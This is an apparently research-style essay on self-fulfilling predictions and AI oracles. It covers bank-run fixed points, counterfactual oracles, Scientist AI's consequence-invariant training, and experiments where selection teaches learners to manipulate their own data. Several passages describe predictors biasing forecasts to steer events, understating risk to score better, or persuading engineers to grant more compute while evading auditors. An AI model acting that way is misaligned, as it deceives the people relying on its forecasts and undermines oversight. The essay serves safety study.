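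Interventions help less when the supposition is logically impossible. Suppose a trading program's code provably outputs "buy" on a certain input, and a user asks what would happen if it output "sell". An intervention could change one machine's output, but every other copy would still buy. Supposing that the program itself outputs "sell" requires specifying what happens to all its copies and to every other program that resembles or predicts it. Soares and Fallenstein say this would take a graph with logical links as well as causal ones, and that nobody knows how to construct one in general. A copy might be in another programming language, and another program might match this one only 80% of the time. Searching for proofs of what would follow from "sell" doesn't work either, because the supposition contradicts the code and a contradiction implies everything. Until a predictor works out what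 the program does, it can give "sell" some probability and condition on it.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a simple case of the difficulty. Their causal models do not handle logical constraints natively, so a model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds fits the data as well as one in which the pounds determine the kilograms. An intervention that sets the mass in pounds changes the kilograms in the second model, but in the first it leaves them unchanged and makes the two masses inconsistent.

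In functional decision theory, an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain output. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that the theory does not explain how to calculate probabilities when that supposition is mathematically false. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses that option, which is possible even when it is false.

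The user with the trading program could also ask what would happen if the firm had installed a program that sells. That question has an answer, but as with the rate cut, the user has to choose between conditioning and intervening. The two can give different numbers because firms that install such programs may differ from this one in other ways.

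## Does choosing between self-consistent answers bring a decision problem back?

A predictor never has to choose an interest rate, but someone has to choose which of its answers to publish. When publishing a probability affects the event it is about, more than one probability can be correct if published, and the evidence does not determine which one people should see.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast that shops will run out of flour can empty the shelves, and a forecast of heavy traffic can clear a road. A model is performatively stable if its predictions fit the outcomes that follow when people act on them, rather than past outcomes.

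Bengio and colleagues state a similar condition for a single released answer $q$:

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \text{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y\mid x)=q)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the Predictor's estimate of the probability of $y$ if the scaffold releases the number $q$. An answer that meets the condition is self-consistent, also called a fixed point. A query may have several such answers, or none.

### Three correct forecasts of a bank run

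Suppose that savers read a forecast $q$ of the probability of a run on their bank this week, and that the run then happens with probability

$$f(q)=0.1+0.8\,(3q^2-2q^3).$$

With a forecast of 0, the chance of a run is 10%, and with a forecast of 1, it is 90%. In between, the chance rises along an S-shaped curve. Few savers react to a low forecast, but the number who react grows quickly once the forecast gets near one half.

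A forecast is self-consistent if $f(q)=q$. This equation has three solutions, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12\pm\tfrac{\sqrt2}{4}$, or about 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854. Whichever of these the scaffold publishes, a run happens with that probability, so all three forecasts are accurate. But a run is nearly six times as likely after the highest forecast as after the lowest.

Sometimes nobody makes the choice deliberately. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.45, sees that runs follow such forecasts 44% of the time, publishes 0.44 next, and keeps updating this way. The forecasts drift down to 0.146. If the forecaster starts just above 0.5, they drift up to 0.854. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms converges to performative stability, but convergence alone doesn't determine which stable point a system reaches. Once the system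 reaches one, the data it generates may make that point look like the best option. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) illustrates this lock-in with a navigation system that appears optimal for the traffic pattern it has created.

There is some experimental evidence that people move toward some arbitrary predictions but not others. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants played five rounds of a Newcomb-like game in which they took either one box or two, and an AI system predicted their choice using a fixed policy they didn't know about. When the system always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose because participants changed their behaviour. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same.

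Readers have some control over which forecasts are self-consistent. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a powerful predictor can control someone by selecting between the consistent possibilities, but that the person chooses their own pattern of responses. If a government introduced deposit insurance that made savers calmer and reduced the 0.8 in the formula to 0.2, the only self-consistent forecast would be about 0.106. An individual saver can't make that change.

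### A map that nobody can get right

Demski and Garrabrant also give an example with no correct answer. Someone wants to map the final route of a road that is still being built. The construction crew will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so any map will be wrong.

Publishing a probability instead of a single route does not always produce a self-consistent answer. Suppose the road can go north or south, and the crew builds north if the published probability of north is at most 0.5 and south otherwise. Any published probability up to 0.5 then makes north certain, and any higher one rules it out, so no number is self-consistent. But if the crew tosses a fair coin to choose the route whenever it sees 0.5, then 0.5 is correct. Randomness plays the same role in game theory. Rock-paper-scissors players who could predict each other would face a similar paradox, which disappears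 if each of them plays every move with probability 1/3.

A self-consistent probability always exists if the response has no jumps. The curve $f$ can't start below 0 or end above 1, so it must meet the line where the forecast equals the result somewhere. When no self-consistent answer exists, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release the answer that comes closest to self-consistency. With the stubborn road crew, the closest answer is 0.5, which is still wrong by 0.5.

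### What the unique posterior settles

Bengio and colleagues reply that performativity does not make the Predictor's target ambiguous. The dataset is fixed before any release, and the Predictor treats released answers as interventions, so the prior and the data determine a single posterior. Ambiguity arises only when the scaffold chooses what to release, which it must do by explicit, audited criteria. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) also describes deploying any predictive model as an intervention.

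The reply works for queries of the form "how likely is a run if the system releases $q$?" The Predictor's answers to these queries make up the curve $f$, and it can compute the whole curve without preferring any of the three points where $f(q)=q$.

The plain query "how likely is a run?" is harder, because the answer depends on what the scaffold is going to release. The posterior averages over the possibilities:

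$$P(\text{run})=\sum_q P(\text{the scaffold releases }q)\,f(q)$$

If the Predictor assigns probability 3/4 to a release of 0.146 and 1/4 to a release of 0.854, its plain answer is the average, 0.32. This answer is unique but not self-consistent, since publishing it would make the probability of a run 0.30. If the Predictor is instead certain that the scaffold will release 0.854, its plain answer is 0.854, and releasing that number confirms the expectation. The posterior is therefore unique partly because it already includes an expectation about the system's own releases.

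Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the choice between self-consistent answers matters. A marker moves along a line, one step at a time. If the released forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, the marker moves right with that probability, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A forecaster could steer the marker to position 10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever it is to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and all of these forecasts would be accurate.

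Bengio and colleagues show that a predictor cannot favor 10 over −10 if it treats futures alike whenever the prior does. Its forecasts have to be mirror images around position 0, so any pull toward 10 on one side comes with an equal pull toward −10 on the other. It could still pull the marker toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The result also assumes a prior under which all released values are equally probable. If the prior were certain of one particular set of self-consistent forecasts, a predictor that repeated them would also pass the test. The Predictor is therefore neutral only relative to its prior, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

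Their paper is also inconsistent about which number the system releases. In the formula for the increase in harm, $q$ is at least an approximate solution of the consistency condition. But the safety theorem covers the guarded system, whose definition sets $q$ to the plain estimate $Q(y\mid x)$. For the bank, the first could be 0.146 and the second 0.32.

### Is there a neutral criterion?

Accuracy cannot be used to choose between 0.146 and 0.854. Under the scoring rule from the card game, the expected loss of a self-consistent forecast $q$ is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.125 for both. It is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, so choosing by accuracy favours more predictable outcomes. A forecast of certain ruin that made itself true would have zero loss. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two mechanisms, learning and steering, and one cannot tell from a good score which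 of them produced it.

If the scaffold chose the forecast with the best expected score among all forecasts, it wouldn't even release a self-consistent one. If it publishes 0.03, the run happens with probability 0.10, but the expected loss is about 0.097, which is lower than 0.125. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only the true belief scores best) has cases where the best-scoring report is not self-consistent. This can happen even when exactly one self-consistent report exists.

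A rule that treats the two outcomes alike gives 0.5. The curve is symmetric between "run" and "no run", because $f(1-q)=1-f(q)$, and 0.5 is the only self-consistent answer that stays the same when the two are swapped. But releasing 0.5 makes a run more than three times as likely as releasing 0.146 would.

A purely numerical rule such as "release the lowest self-consistent answer" is not neutral either, because whoever words the question chooses the outcome. If a user asks how likely a run is, the scaffold releases 0.146. If the user asks how likely the bank is to get through the week without a run, the self-consistent answers are the same three numbers and the scaffold again releases 0.146, but this now implies a 0.854 probability of a run.

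To change as little as possible, the scaffold could instead release the self-consistent answer closest to the probability of a run if no forecast were released. In a calm week, when that probability is 0.02, this rule selects 0.146. In a nervous week, when it is 0.7, the rule selects 0.854 and so makes a run more likely, even though another accurate forecast would have lowered that probability to 0.146.

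Game theorists have a similar problem when a game has several equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no player gains by changing only their own. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports that there is no generally agreed criterion for selecting one, and that a game in its collection has 10,051 symmetric equilibria. The paper uses a procedure that favours equilibria with the best joint payoff or those that are safest for players unsure of what others will do. These two criteria can conflict in a bank run. Savers do best together if they all leave their money in the bank, but a saver who doubts the others is safer withdrawing it.

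*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) proposes a measure called equilibrium selection risk, which is positive when deploying a system moves society toward an equilibrium with lower welfare. Someone must first define welfare. The paper's example definitions include the total of everyone's expected payoffs and the payoff of whoever is worst off, and these can rank two equilibria differently.

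Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose the safer answer, so they do not require it to be neutral between outcomes. For the bank run, the safer answer is 0.146, and few people would object to that choice. But suppose an election forecast affects turnout, and two self-consistent forecasts would lead to different winners. The designers would then have to treat one candidate's victory as the harm or use some other criterion, and either way they would be influencing the election.

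*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which an AI assistant helped to write, proposes answering with a set of values instead of picking one number. It proves that a self-consistent, non-empty set always exists and that this set reduces to the usual single number when the answer doesn't affect the outcome. A variant treats all self-fulfilling values even-handedly.

The set is more informative than 0.5 alone because it shows that the outcome depends on what people expect. A central bank that saw it could lend to the bank before savers panicked. But if the set were published, savers would react to it too, and the probability of a run would then depend on how they read it, since some might focus on 0.146 and others on 0.854. The scaffold also has to decide whether the central bank should see the set before savers do.

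### Staying silent

The guardrail compares releasing each forecast with releasing none. In the calm week, the probability of a run is 0.02 if the scaffold releases no forecast. Releasing even the lowest self-consistent forecast raises this to 0.146, which multiplies the odds of a run by about 8.4. A guardrail that blocks any doubling of the odds would therefore withhold all three answers.

Withholding a forecast can also affect the outcome. Savers who are used to a weekly forecast may take a missing one as a bad sign. Suppose this raises the probability of a run to 0.3. Releasing the forecast of 0.146 would then lower the risk, so the guardrail would allow it.

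The effect of silence also depends on the rule for when the scaffold stays silent. If savers learn that it withholds a forecast whenever every self-consistent answer is alarming, they can infer much the same from silence as from an alarming forecast. Alice had the same problem with Bob in the card game. The guardrail's comparison misses this effect because it changes one release and keeps the rule for all other queries fixed. A separate measure in the 2026 paper compares the whole release policy with permanent silence. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that this overall risk is acceptable, since many individually acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect.

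### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

Another option is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. The answer then has no effect on the event, so the problem of several self-consistent answers doesn't arise. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes training a question-answering system, or oracle, to do this.

In their design, a random "erasure" occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads what it said. Only accuracy during erasures earns a reward, so under a proper scoring rule the best answer to a question about a quantity $F$ is

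$$\mathbb{E}(F\mid\text{erasure}),$$

the value to expect if nobody reads the answer. They call this design a counterfactual oracle.

The oracle's answers can be wrong once people read them. In the calm week, it would answer 0.02, and publishing that number would lead to a run with probability 0.10. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the same kind of error in a simulation with 26 fictional companies. A small neural network learned to predict each company's profit. When a forecast was public, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. For a company that would have earned 6, a correct counterfactual forecast of 6 led to an actual profit of 7.8. A self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

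How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acts on them. For example, an authority deciding whether to evacuate a valley needs to know how many people a flood would kill without a warning. But a driver choosing a road needs a prediction that accounts for how other drivers respond to it, because if a navigation app tells everyone which road would be clear without its advice, that road may fill up.

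The design also has practical limits. The outcome must be measurable during an erasure, so if the question is whether a treatment works, someone must give the treatment without having seen the answer. Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could then be predicting a world changed by the second one's answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) extends this concern to other AI systems, whose predictions may shape the world even if people ignore the first system's. It concludes that the hypothetical world probably has to contain no powerful AI systems. That would make the answers less relevant to a world that does contain them.

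Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest asking a trained predictor a similar question by telling it to suppose that its output has no influence, which makes erasures unnecessary. As with any supposition, the answer is undefined if the supposition contradicts the training data, so they also suggest using a second instance of the system to check whether showing people the first instance's answer would cause harm. That check is again a decision about what to release.

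### Is the whole system an agent?

According to the 2026 paper, a scaffold that also calls an AI agent can make the whole system an agent. The bank example shows that this can also happen without a second AI. A scaffold that releases 0.146 because a bank run is harmful has a preference that does not come from the evidence, so it is goal-directed under the three-part account.

The causal test of Kenton and colleagues gives the same result for this scaffold. Suppose that a forecast of 0.146 made savers complacent and led to a worse crisis later, while a forecast of 0.854 prompted the central bank to prevent one. A scaffold that minimised harm would switch to the higher forecast. If its releases had no effect, there would be no reason to switch. Its behaviour therefore adapts to the effects of its releases, even if the Predictor's estimates never favour one outcome.

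The decision problem does come back, but outside the Predictor and in an easier form. The scaffold has a short list of options and a function $f$ that gives the result of each, so it is in Alexei's position and doesn't have to prove anything about its own choice. People can also read the scaffold's criterion and object to it, which they couldn't do if the preference were hidden in a neural network.

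The scaffold loses this advantage when readers respond to its rule as well as to its numbers, as the savers do when they learn what silence means. The function $f$ then changes with the rule, and the scaffold faces a Newcomb-like problem. Requiring self-consistency still offers some protection. If a bank is so weak that every self-consistent forecast is high, the requirement prevents the scaffold from releasing a reassuring 0.146.

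Self-consistency does not limit how much the criterion can affect outcomes across many queries. If 20 separate forecasts each have two self-consistent answers, the scaffold can choose from $2^{20}$ combinations, just over a million, and all the forecasts will be accurate whichever it chooses. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape outcomes while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true results. An auditor who only checked the forecasts against events would therefore not discover which outcomes the scaffold had favoured, and would have to inspect the criterion and the answers it rejected.

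## Does training reward a predictor for changing the world?

A preference for certain outcomes would be harder to find in the Predictor than in the scaffold's readable code, so it matters whether training could create one there. Even training a system only to reduce its errors might do so, because a predictor can reduce its errors by making the world easier to predict as well as by describing it more accurately.

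Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* illustrates the worry with a story about a prediction machine that might learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The story grew out of his earlier post on partial agency. A full agent would use every route to a better score, while a partial agent ignores some of them. A good predictor is a partial agent because it fits its forecasts to the world without changing the world to match them. Only some kinds of training favour such a system.

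### One score, three ways to train

In the bank example, publishing a forecast $q$ makes the probability of a run $f(q)=0.1+0.8(3q^2-2q^3)$. The expected squared error of the published forecast is

$$L(q)=f(q)(1-q)^2+(1-f(q))q^2=f(q)(1-2q)+q^2,$$

which one can also write as

$$L(q)=f(q)\,(1-f(q))+(f(q)-q)^2.$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second measures how wrong the forecast is. Lowering the forecast from the self-consistent 0.146 to 0.032, the best forecast on the low side, improves the score because it reduces the first term from 0.125 to 0.092 and raises the second from zero to only 0.005. The true probability is then 0.102, so the forecast understates the risk by a factor of three. By symmetry, a forecast of 0.968 scores equally well, and it makes a run 90% likely.

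Suppose developers train only on weeks that are already over, and nobody saw the predictor's forecasts in those weeks. If runs happened in a fraction $r$ of comparable weeks, the expected error of a forecast $q$ is $r(1-r)+(r-q)^2$. No forecast can change $r$, so the best forecast is $r$, and a predictor gains nothing from being able to influence savers. The same holds when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a language model for accuracy on questions with known answers, provided nobody saw its forecasts before the outcomes were settled.

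Now suppose that the developers publish the forecasts, add the results to the data and train again. As in the last section, retraining leads to one of the self-consistent answers. Retraining does not reward a forecast for making runs more predictable, but choosing between versions by the accuracy of their published forecasts does. Suppose version A publishes a forecast of 0.146 for one group of banks and version B publishes 0.032 for another. A's average error is 0.125 and B's is 0.097, so the developers keep B. Single results are noisy, so each version would need about 700 of them before the difference reached two standard errors. If runs at different banks were independent, a version that covered 700 banks could collect that many in a week.

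Version B loses this advantage if the developers score both versions on the same banks. Even when savers see B's forecast, its error is 0.097, while the error of A's unpublished forecast is 0.094. B's forecast makes the banks calmer, which improves both scores, but A's forecast is closer to the true probability of 0.102.

In the third arrangement, developers use reinforcement learning on the scores of published forecasts. The algorithm tries slightly different forecasts and makes the ones that score well more frequent. No second version is necessary for this to reward influence. On average, the algorithm follows the slope of the whole error,

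$$L'(q)=2(q-f(q))+f'(q)(1-2q).$$

Ordinary supervised training on the same published forecasts compares each forecast with what happened and treats the outcome as fixed. It therefore follows only the first term, which is zero at a self-consistent forecast. The second term comes from the forecast's effect on the outcome. At a forecast of 0.146, the second term is about 0.42, so reinforcement learning pushes the forecast down until the two terms cancel at 0.032. A forecast that starts above one half ends at 0.968.

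Programmers can remove the second term with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when calculating how to adjust the system. This gives a precise meaning to partial agency, in which the system changes its forecast to reduce the error, but the calculation leaves out one of the ways the forecast affects that error.

### Can a better scoring rule remove the incentive?

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. Forecasts that affect their own outcomes violate this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out.

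The bank is not an unusual case. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues) proves that if the response curve is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, then with probability one no best-scoring report is self-consistent, setting aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. The formula for $L'(q)$ shows why. At a self-consistent forecast the first term is zero, so the forecast can have the best score only if the second term is also zero. That requires the forecast to be exactly one half or the response curve to be flat at that point.

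The error can be large even when the influence is modest. For squared error and two outcomes, the bound from Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the best-scoring report differs from the true probability by at most half the steepest slope of $f$. If each extra percentage point in the forecast moves the true probability by 0.2 points, the report can be wrong by up to 10 points. In simulations with linear responses, the worst cases reached this limit for slopes up to one half. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10, and for a quarter of the responses it exceeded 0.138.

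If there are only two outcomes and the designers know a limit on the slope of the response, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But the rule must then penalise a mistake near one probability far more than an equal mistake near another, and the ratio grows exponentially as the designers demand more accuracy. A system trained this way might learn little about the probabilities where the penalties are small. The rule also still favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response with a given limit on its slope.

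*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events. It constructs a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

Another solution keeps the scoring rule but judges the forecaster by its regret, which is the difference between its score and the score that the best alternative forecasts would have earned on the same outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that average regret approaches zero in the long run if and only if average prediction error does. This works for the same reason as scoring versions A and B on the same banks, which is that the alternative forecasts also benefit from any calm the published forecast created.

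### What selection did in small experiments

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning systems pick up such incentives. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own data.

In the first test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess is zero for each. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. The high guess reduces accuracy in the current round but makes the next round easier. Learners updated by ordinary gradient descent after every round almost never learned to do this.

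Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side, without changing the error measure. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth and randomly changes the copies' learning rates. With large populations, the learners often made the bad guess because selection had favoured it for its later benefit.

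The second test was a prisoner's dilemma in which each learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered the current round's reward by 0.5 and raised the next round's by 1. Training counted only the current reward, so the learners should have defected. They did under plain training, but selection in large populations often produced cooperation.

This happened even when the program selected between learners after every round and so never added up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and is collecting the reward for it. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in the same way without any selection between learners. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

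Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes a sacrifice, the next one to arrive gets the benefit. This brought the results of both tests close to those of plain training, though with ten learners and selection after every round, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

Another experiment in the same paper simulated a news service. The recommender predicted what users would click, users grew more interested in the topics it showed them, and those who disliked the top article used the service less. Over 20 trials, selection for accuracy made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience and its interests faster. At the same level of accuracy, selection produced more change among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy and less among weaker ones. Context swapping did not work well in this experiment.

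These experiments used tiny networks in environments built to contain the incentive, so they provide little evidence about how often a large predictor would find one like it. They show that a system can behave well under one training procedure and badly under another, even when both use the same error measure. A developer who adds an automatic search for better settings may not think of this as changing the system's objective.

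### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design relies on a fixed dataset and also requires training to exclude any signal that depends on the "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences of releasing answers.

The word "predicted" covers a danger that exists even if no answer leaves the laboratory. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the design, warns against optimising for errors after deployment. A predictor that could anticipate those errors might gain from biased forecasts that persuade engineers to give it more computing power. He therefore excludes anticipated interactions with the world as well as actual ones. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows.)

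Under this requirement, training may still penalise the Predictor for wrongly predicting what would happen after a release, but not because the release would have bad results.

The 2026 paper also gives a formal definition. Take all the possible worlds, each with its history and its future, and rearrange them one-to-one without changing the past or the prior probability of any set of worlds. For example, the rearrangement could swap heads and tails in every fair coin toss after training. Bengio and colleagues call this a consequence shuffle, $\sigma$. It also changes the queries, so "the coin lands heads on Friday" becomes "the coin lands tails on Friday". For any predictor $Q$, let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that answers each query as $Q$ answers the shuffled one:

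$$(\sigma Q)(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x).$$

A predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if $\sigma Q=Q$ for every such shuffle $\sigma$. A training objective $J$ is consequence-invariant if $J(\sigma Q)=J(Q)$. A training process is consequence-invariant if the probability of moving from one predictor to another stays the same when we apply the same shuffle to both.

The Bayesian posterior passes this test because it depends only on the prior and the data, which a shuffle doesn't change. A predictor that gives every query the same answer passes too, so the test does not measure accuracy. A new network with random errors will almost certainly fail it. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the condition on training rather than on every network along the way.

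Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but releasing the first makes heads more likely and releasing the second makes tails more likely. An objective that scores the first higher because it makes heads more likely would have to score the shuffled version of the second higher once heads and tails are swapped. An invariant objective gives each predictor the same score before and after the shuffle, so its ranking can't reverse, and the condition therefore rules out scoring predictors this way.

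In the marker example from the last section, mirror symmetry still let a predictor pull the marker toward one position, 0. Bengio and colleagues give a second example in which the marker moves around a circle and its starting position shifts by a random offset after deployment. Shuffling that offset turns any position into any other, so an invariant predictor cannot steer the marker toward a particular one.

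The formal condition may still miss the false report about the bank. Suppose that a shuffle swaps "run" with "no run" and a released forecast of $q$ with one of $1-q$, under a prior that gives both members of each pair the same probability. Because $L(1-q)=L(q)$, training on the scores of published forecasts satisfies the formal condition, even though it rewards 0.032 over 0.146. This training favours predictable weeks, with or without a run, while the shuffle detects only training that favours one of those outcomes over the other. The informal requirement does exclude this training, because the signal depends on what happened after release. Bengio and colleagues argue that the formal condition excludes training that favours one of two equally probable events, but they leave its exact relation to the informal requirement for later work. They also acknowledge that the formal condition is hard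 to test from a system's behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues suggest meeting the informal requirement by splitting the objective in two. One part learns explanations of the recorded data, and the other derives forecasts from those explanations. A stop-gradient between them prevents errors in the forecasts from changing the explanations. The Predictor's beliefs about how savers behave would then depend only on the records, not on which beliefs lead to more convenient forecasts. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this construction satisfies the formal definition.

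### Effects that training rules do not cover

A forecast can fulfil itself even if training never rewarded it for doing so. After John_Maxwell replied to Demski's story in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), commenters discussed whether a machine with no awareness of itself would be safer. The follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a case where lacking self-awareness would not help. Suppose the machine's world model includes a predictor whose forecasts always seem to come true, but does not identify that predictor as the machine itself. The machine calculates what the predictor will say, how people will respond, and what the predictor must therefore say, repeating these steps until the story is consistent. This calculation itself produces a self-fulfilling forecast. Bengio and colleagues avoid this particular loop by treating each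 released answer as an intervention.

A dataset also stays fixed for only one training run. The next dataset can include records of what happened after earlier releases, so a later Predictor may learn from weeks that an earlier one made calmer or more alarming. This doesn't earn the earlier one any reward, because its training is over. Candidates for the next version are all scored on the same records, so the comparison favours the more accurate one, as it did with versions A and B on the same banks.

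The advantage can return when separate laboratories compete. Suppose each laboratory trains a series of predictors, starts each new one from the last, and learns mainly from its own customers. A predictor that tends to give low forecasts then inherits records from banks that its predecessor's low forecasts had calmed. This resembles the correlation Krueger and colleagues found in learners that cooperated because they had cooperated before. Both laboratories could follow the rules for consequence-invariant training, but customers who compared their published records would see a 22% lower average error from the laboratory that understated the risk. If customers switched to that laboratory, they would be selecting predictors in a way that the rules prohibit inside a laboratory.

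Customers could catch this false report by checking calibration, comparing the forecasts with how often the events happened. After 100 forecasts of 0.032, they would expect about three runs and see about ten. They would notice this discrepancy long before they could detect the difference in average error. But this check would not catch influence through self-consistent forecasts.

Developers also select on consequences if they abandon a design because its published forecasts did badly, even if each training run used only fixed data. A strict ban on such selection would require them to ignore the clearest evidence that a system doesn't work. They could keep some of that evidence by testing each design on forecasts that they seal until the outcome is known, but these tests would not show how well the design predicts the effects of its own published answers.

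## What can a predictor guarantee when the true world is not among its hypotheses?

Training that rewards only accuracy on fixed data produces, at best, the answers that the prior and the data support. If the prior gives no weight to the true world, even perfect training produces a posterior over only false hypotheses. One guarantee still holds in that case, but it covers less than most users of a predictor would want.

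Realizability is the assumption that the prior gives the true world positive probability, however small. Game theorists call the same property a grain of truth. The assumption is natural for Alexei, who can hold every possible game in his head, but a predictor inside its world has less room. A memory of $N$ bits has $2^N$ possible states, while a world that contains this memory and one other bit has $2^{N+1}$, so the predictor can't have a separate state for every state of the world. Demski and Garrabrant add that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include every detail of the predictor, so it would be as big as the whole predictor.

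A short program can describe something large. For example, a few lines of code can print a million digits of π. A small predictor might even store the true laws of physics. But its working models of banks, weather and people will leave most things out, and each will be false in some respect.

### The guarantee that survives

The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 for an event that occurs has a loss of 0.11, and a forecast of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The probability a predictor gives to a whole sequence is the product of its successive forecasts, so its total log loss is minus the logarithm of that probability.

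A Bayesian predictor gives the sequence $x$ the average of its hypotheses' probabilities, weighted by the prior $\pi$:

$$M(x)=\sum_h \pi(h)\,h(x).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so $M(x)$ is at least as large as any one of them, $\pi(h)\,h(x)$. Taking minus the logarithm of both gives

$$-\log M(x)\;\le\;-\log h(x)-\log\pi(h).$$

The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis $h$ by at most $-\log\pi(h)$. The derivation does not assume that any hypothesis is true. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000, the mixture's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most about 6.9 nats, however long the sequence is. Over 10,000 forecasts, that is less than 0.0007 nats per forecast. Under a prior that gives an $\ell$-bit program the weight $2^{-\ell}$, the mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by at most $\ell$ bits.

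Demski and Garrabrant explain the result by treating the hypotheses as experts. The mixture gives an expert more weight whenever that expert predicts better than the mixture does, so its predictions approach those of a consistently better expert before it has accumulated much more loss than that expert. They conclude that one can use Solomonoff's prior without assuming that the world is computable. In any world, the mixture predicts almost as well in total as any computable method.

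### Why agents get less

Demski and Garrabrant describe two of the known guarantees for AIXI's actions. Both require realizability, unlike the guarantee for its predictions. If the environment is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior, AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward, which follows almost directly from its definition. The second guarantee is for a modified AIXI that uses Thompson sampling, meaning it picks a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true. In the long run, this version acts optimally in any environment that behaves like a computer program with access to coin flips.

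Good predictions are easier to guarantee than good actions because each observation tests every hypothesis, whereas an agent sees the results only of the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses agents with "dogmatic beliefs", such as that any departure from the current policy would be a catastrophe. An agent with this belief never departs from its policy, so it never finds out that the belief is wrong. This can happen even if the true environment is among its hypotheses.

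The bound covers only forecasts that can be checked against an observed outcome, so it doesn't apply to a predictor's answers about rate cuts that nobody makes or facts that nobody observes.

The bound also assumes that the predictor updates after every observation, but the Scientist AI Predictor's dataset stays fixed until the next training run. If conditions change in the meantime, the Predictor can fall further behind some neglected hypothesis with every forecast, unless users include the new observations in their queries. Bengio and colleagues address this by requiring that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones.

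### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose a predictor has only two hypotheses about a coin: that it lands heads 1/4 of the time and that it lands heads 3/4 of the time. The predictor gives them equal weight at first. The coin is actually fair.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "3/4" by three, and each tail divides them by three. After $H$ heads and $T$ tails,

$$\log\frac{P(3/4)}{P(1/4)}=(H-T)\ln 3.$$

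The difference between heads and tails rises and falls at random. After 100 flips its median size is 6, which gives odds of $3^6$, or 729 to 1, in favour of one of the false hypotheses. More than a third of the time the difference is at least 10, and the odds are then at least 59,049 to 1.

The favoured hypothesis also changes infinitely often with probability one, though the changes become rarer. The two hypotheses tie about 7 times on average in the first 100 flips and about 79 times in the first 10,000, and after each tie either is equally likely to take the lead.

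The forecasts are badly calibrated as a result. When heads lead tails by six, the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.749 on the next flip, but in the long run about half of such flips land heads. Before it saw any data, the predictor averaged its two hypotheses and forecast 0.5, which was correct.

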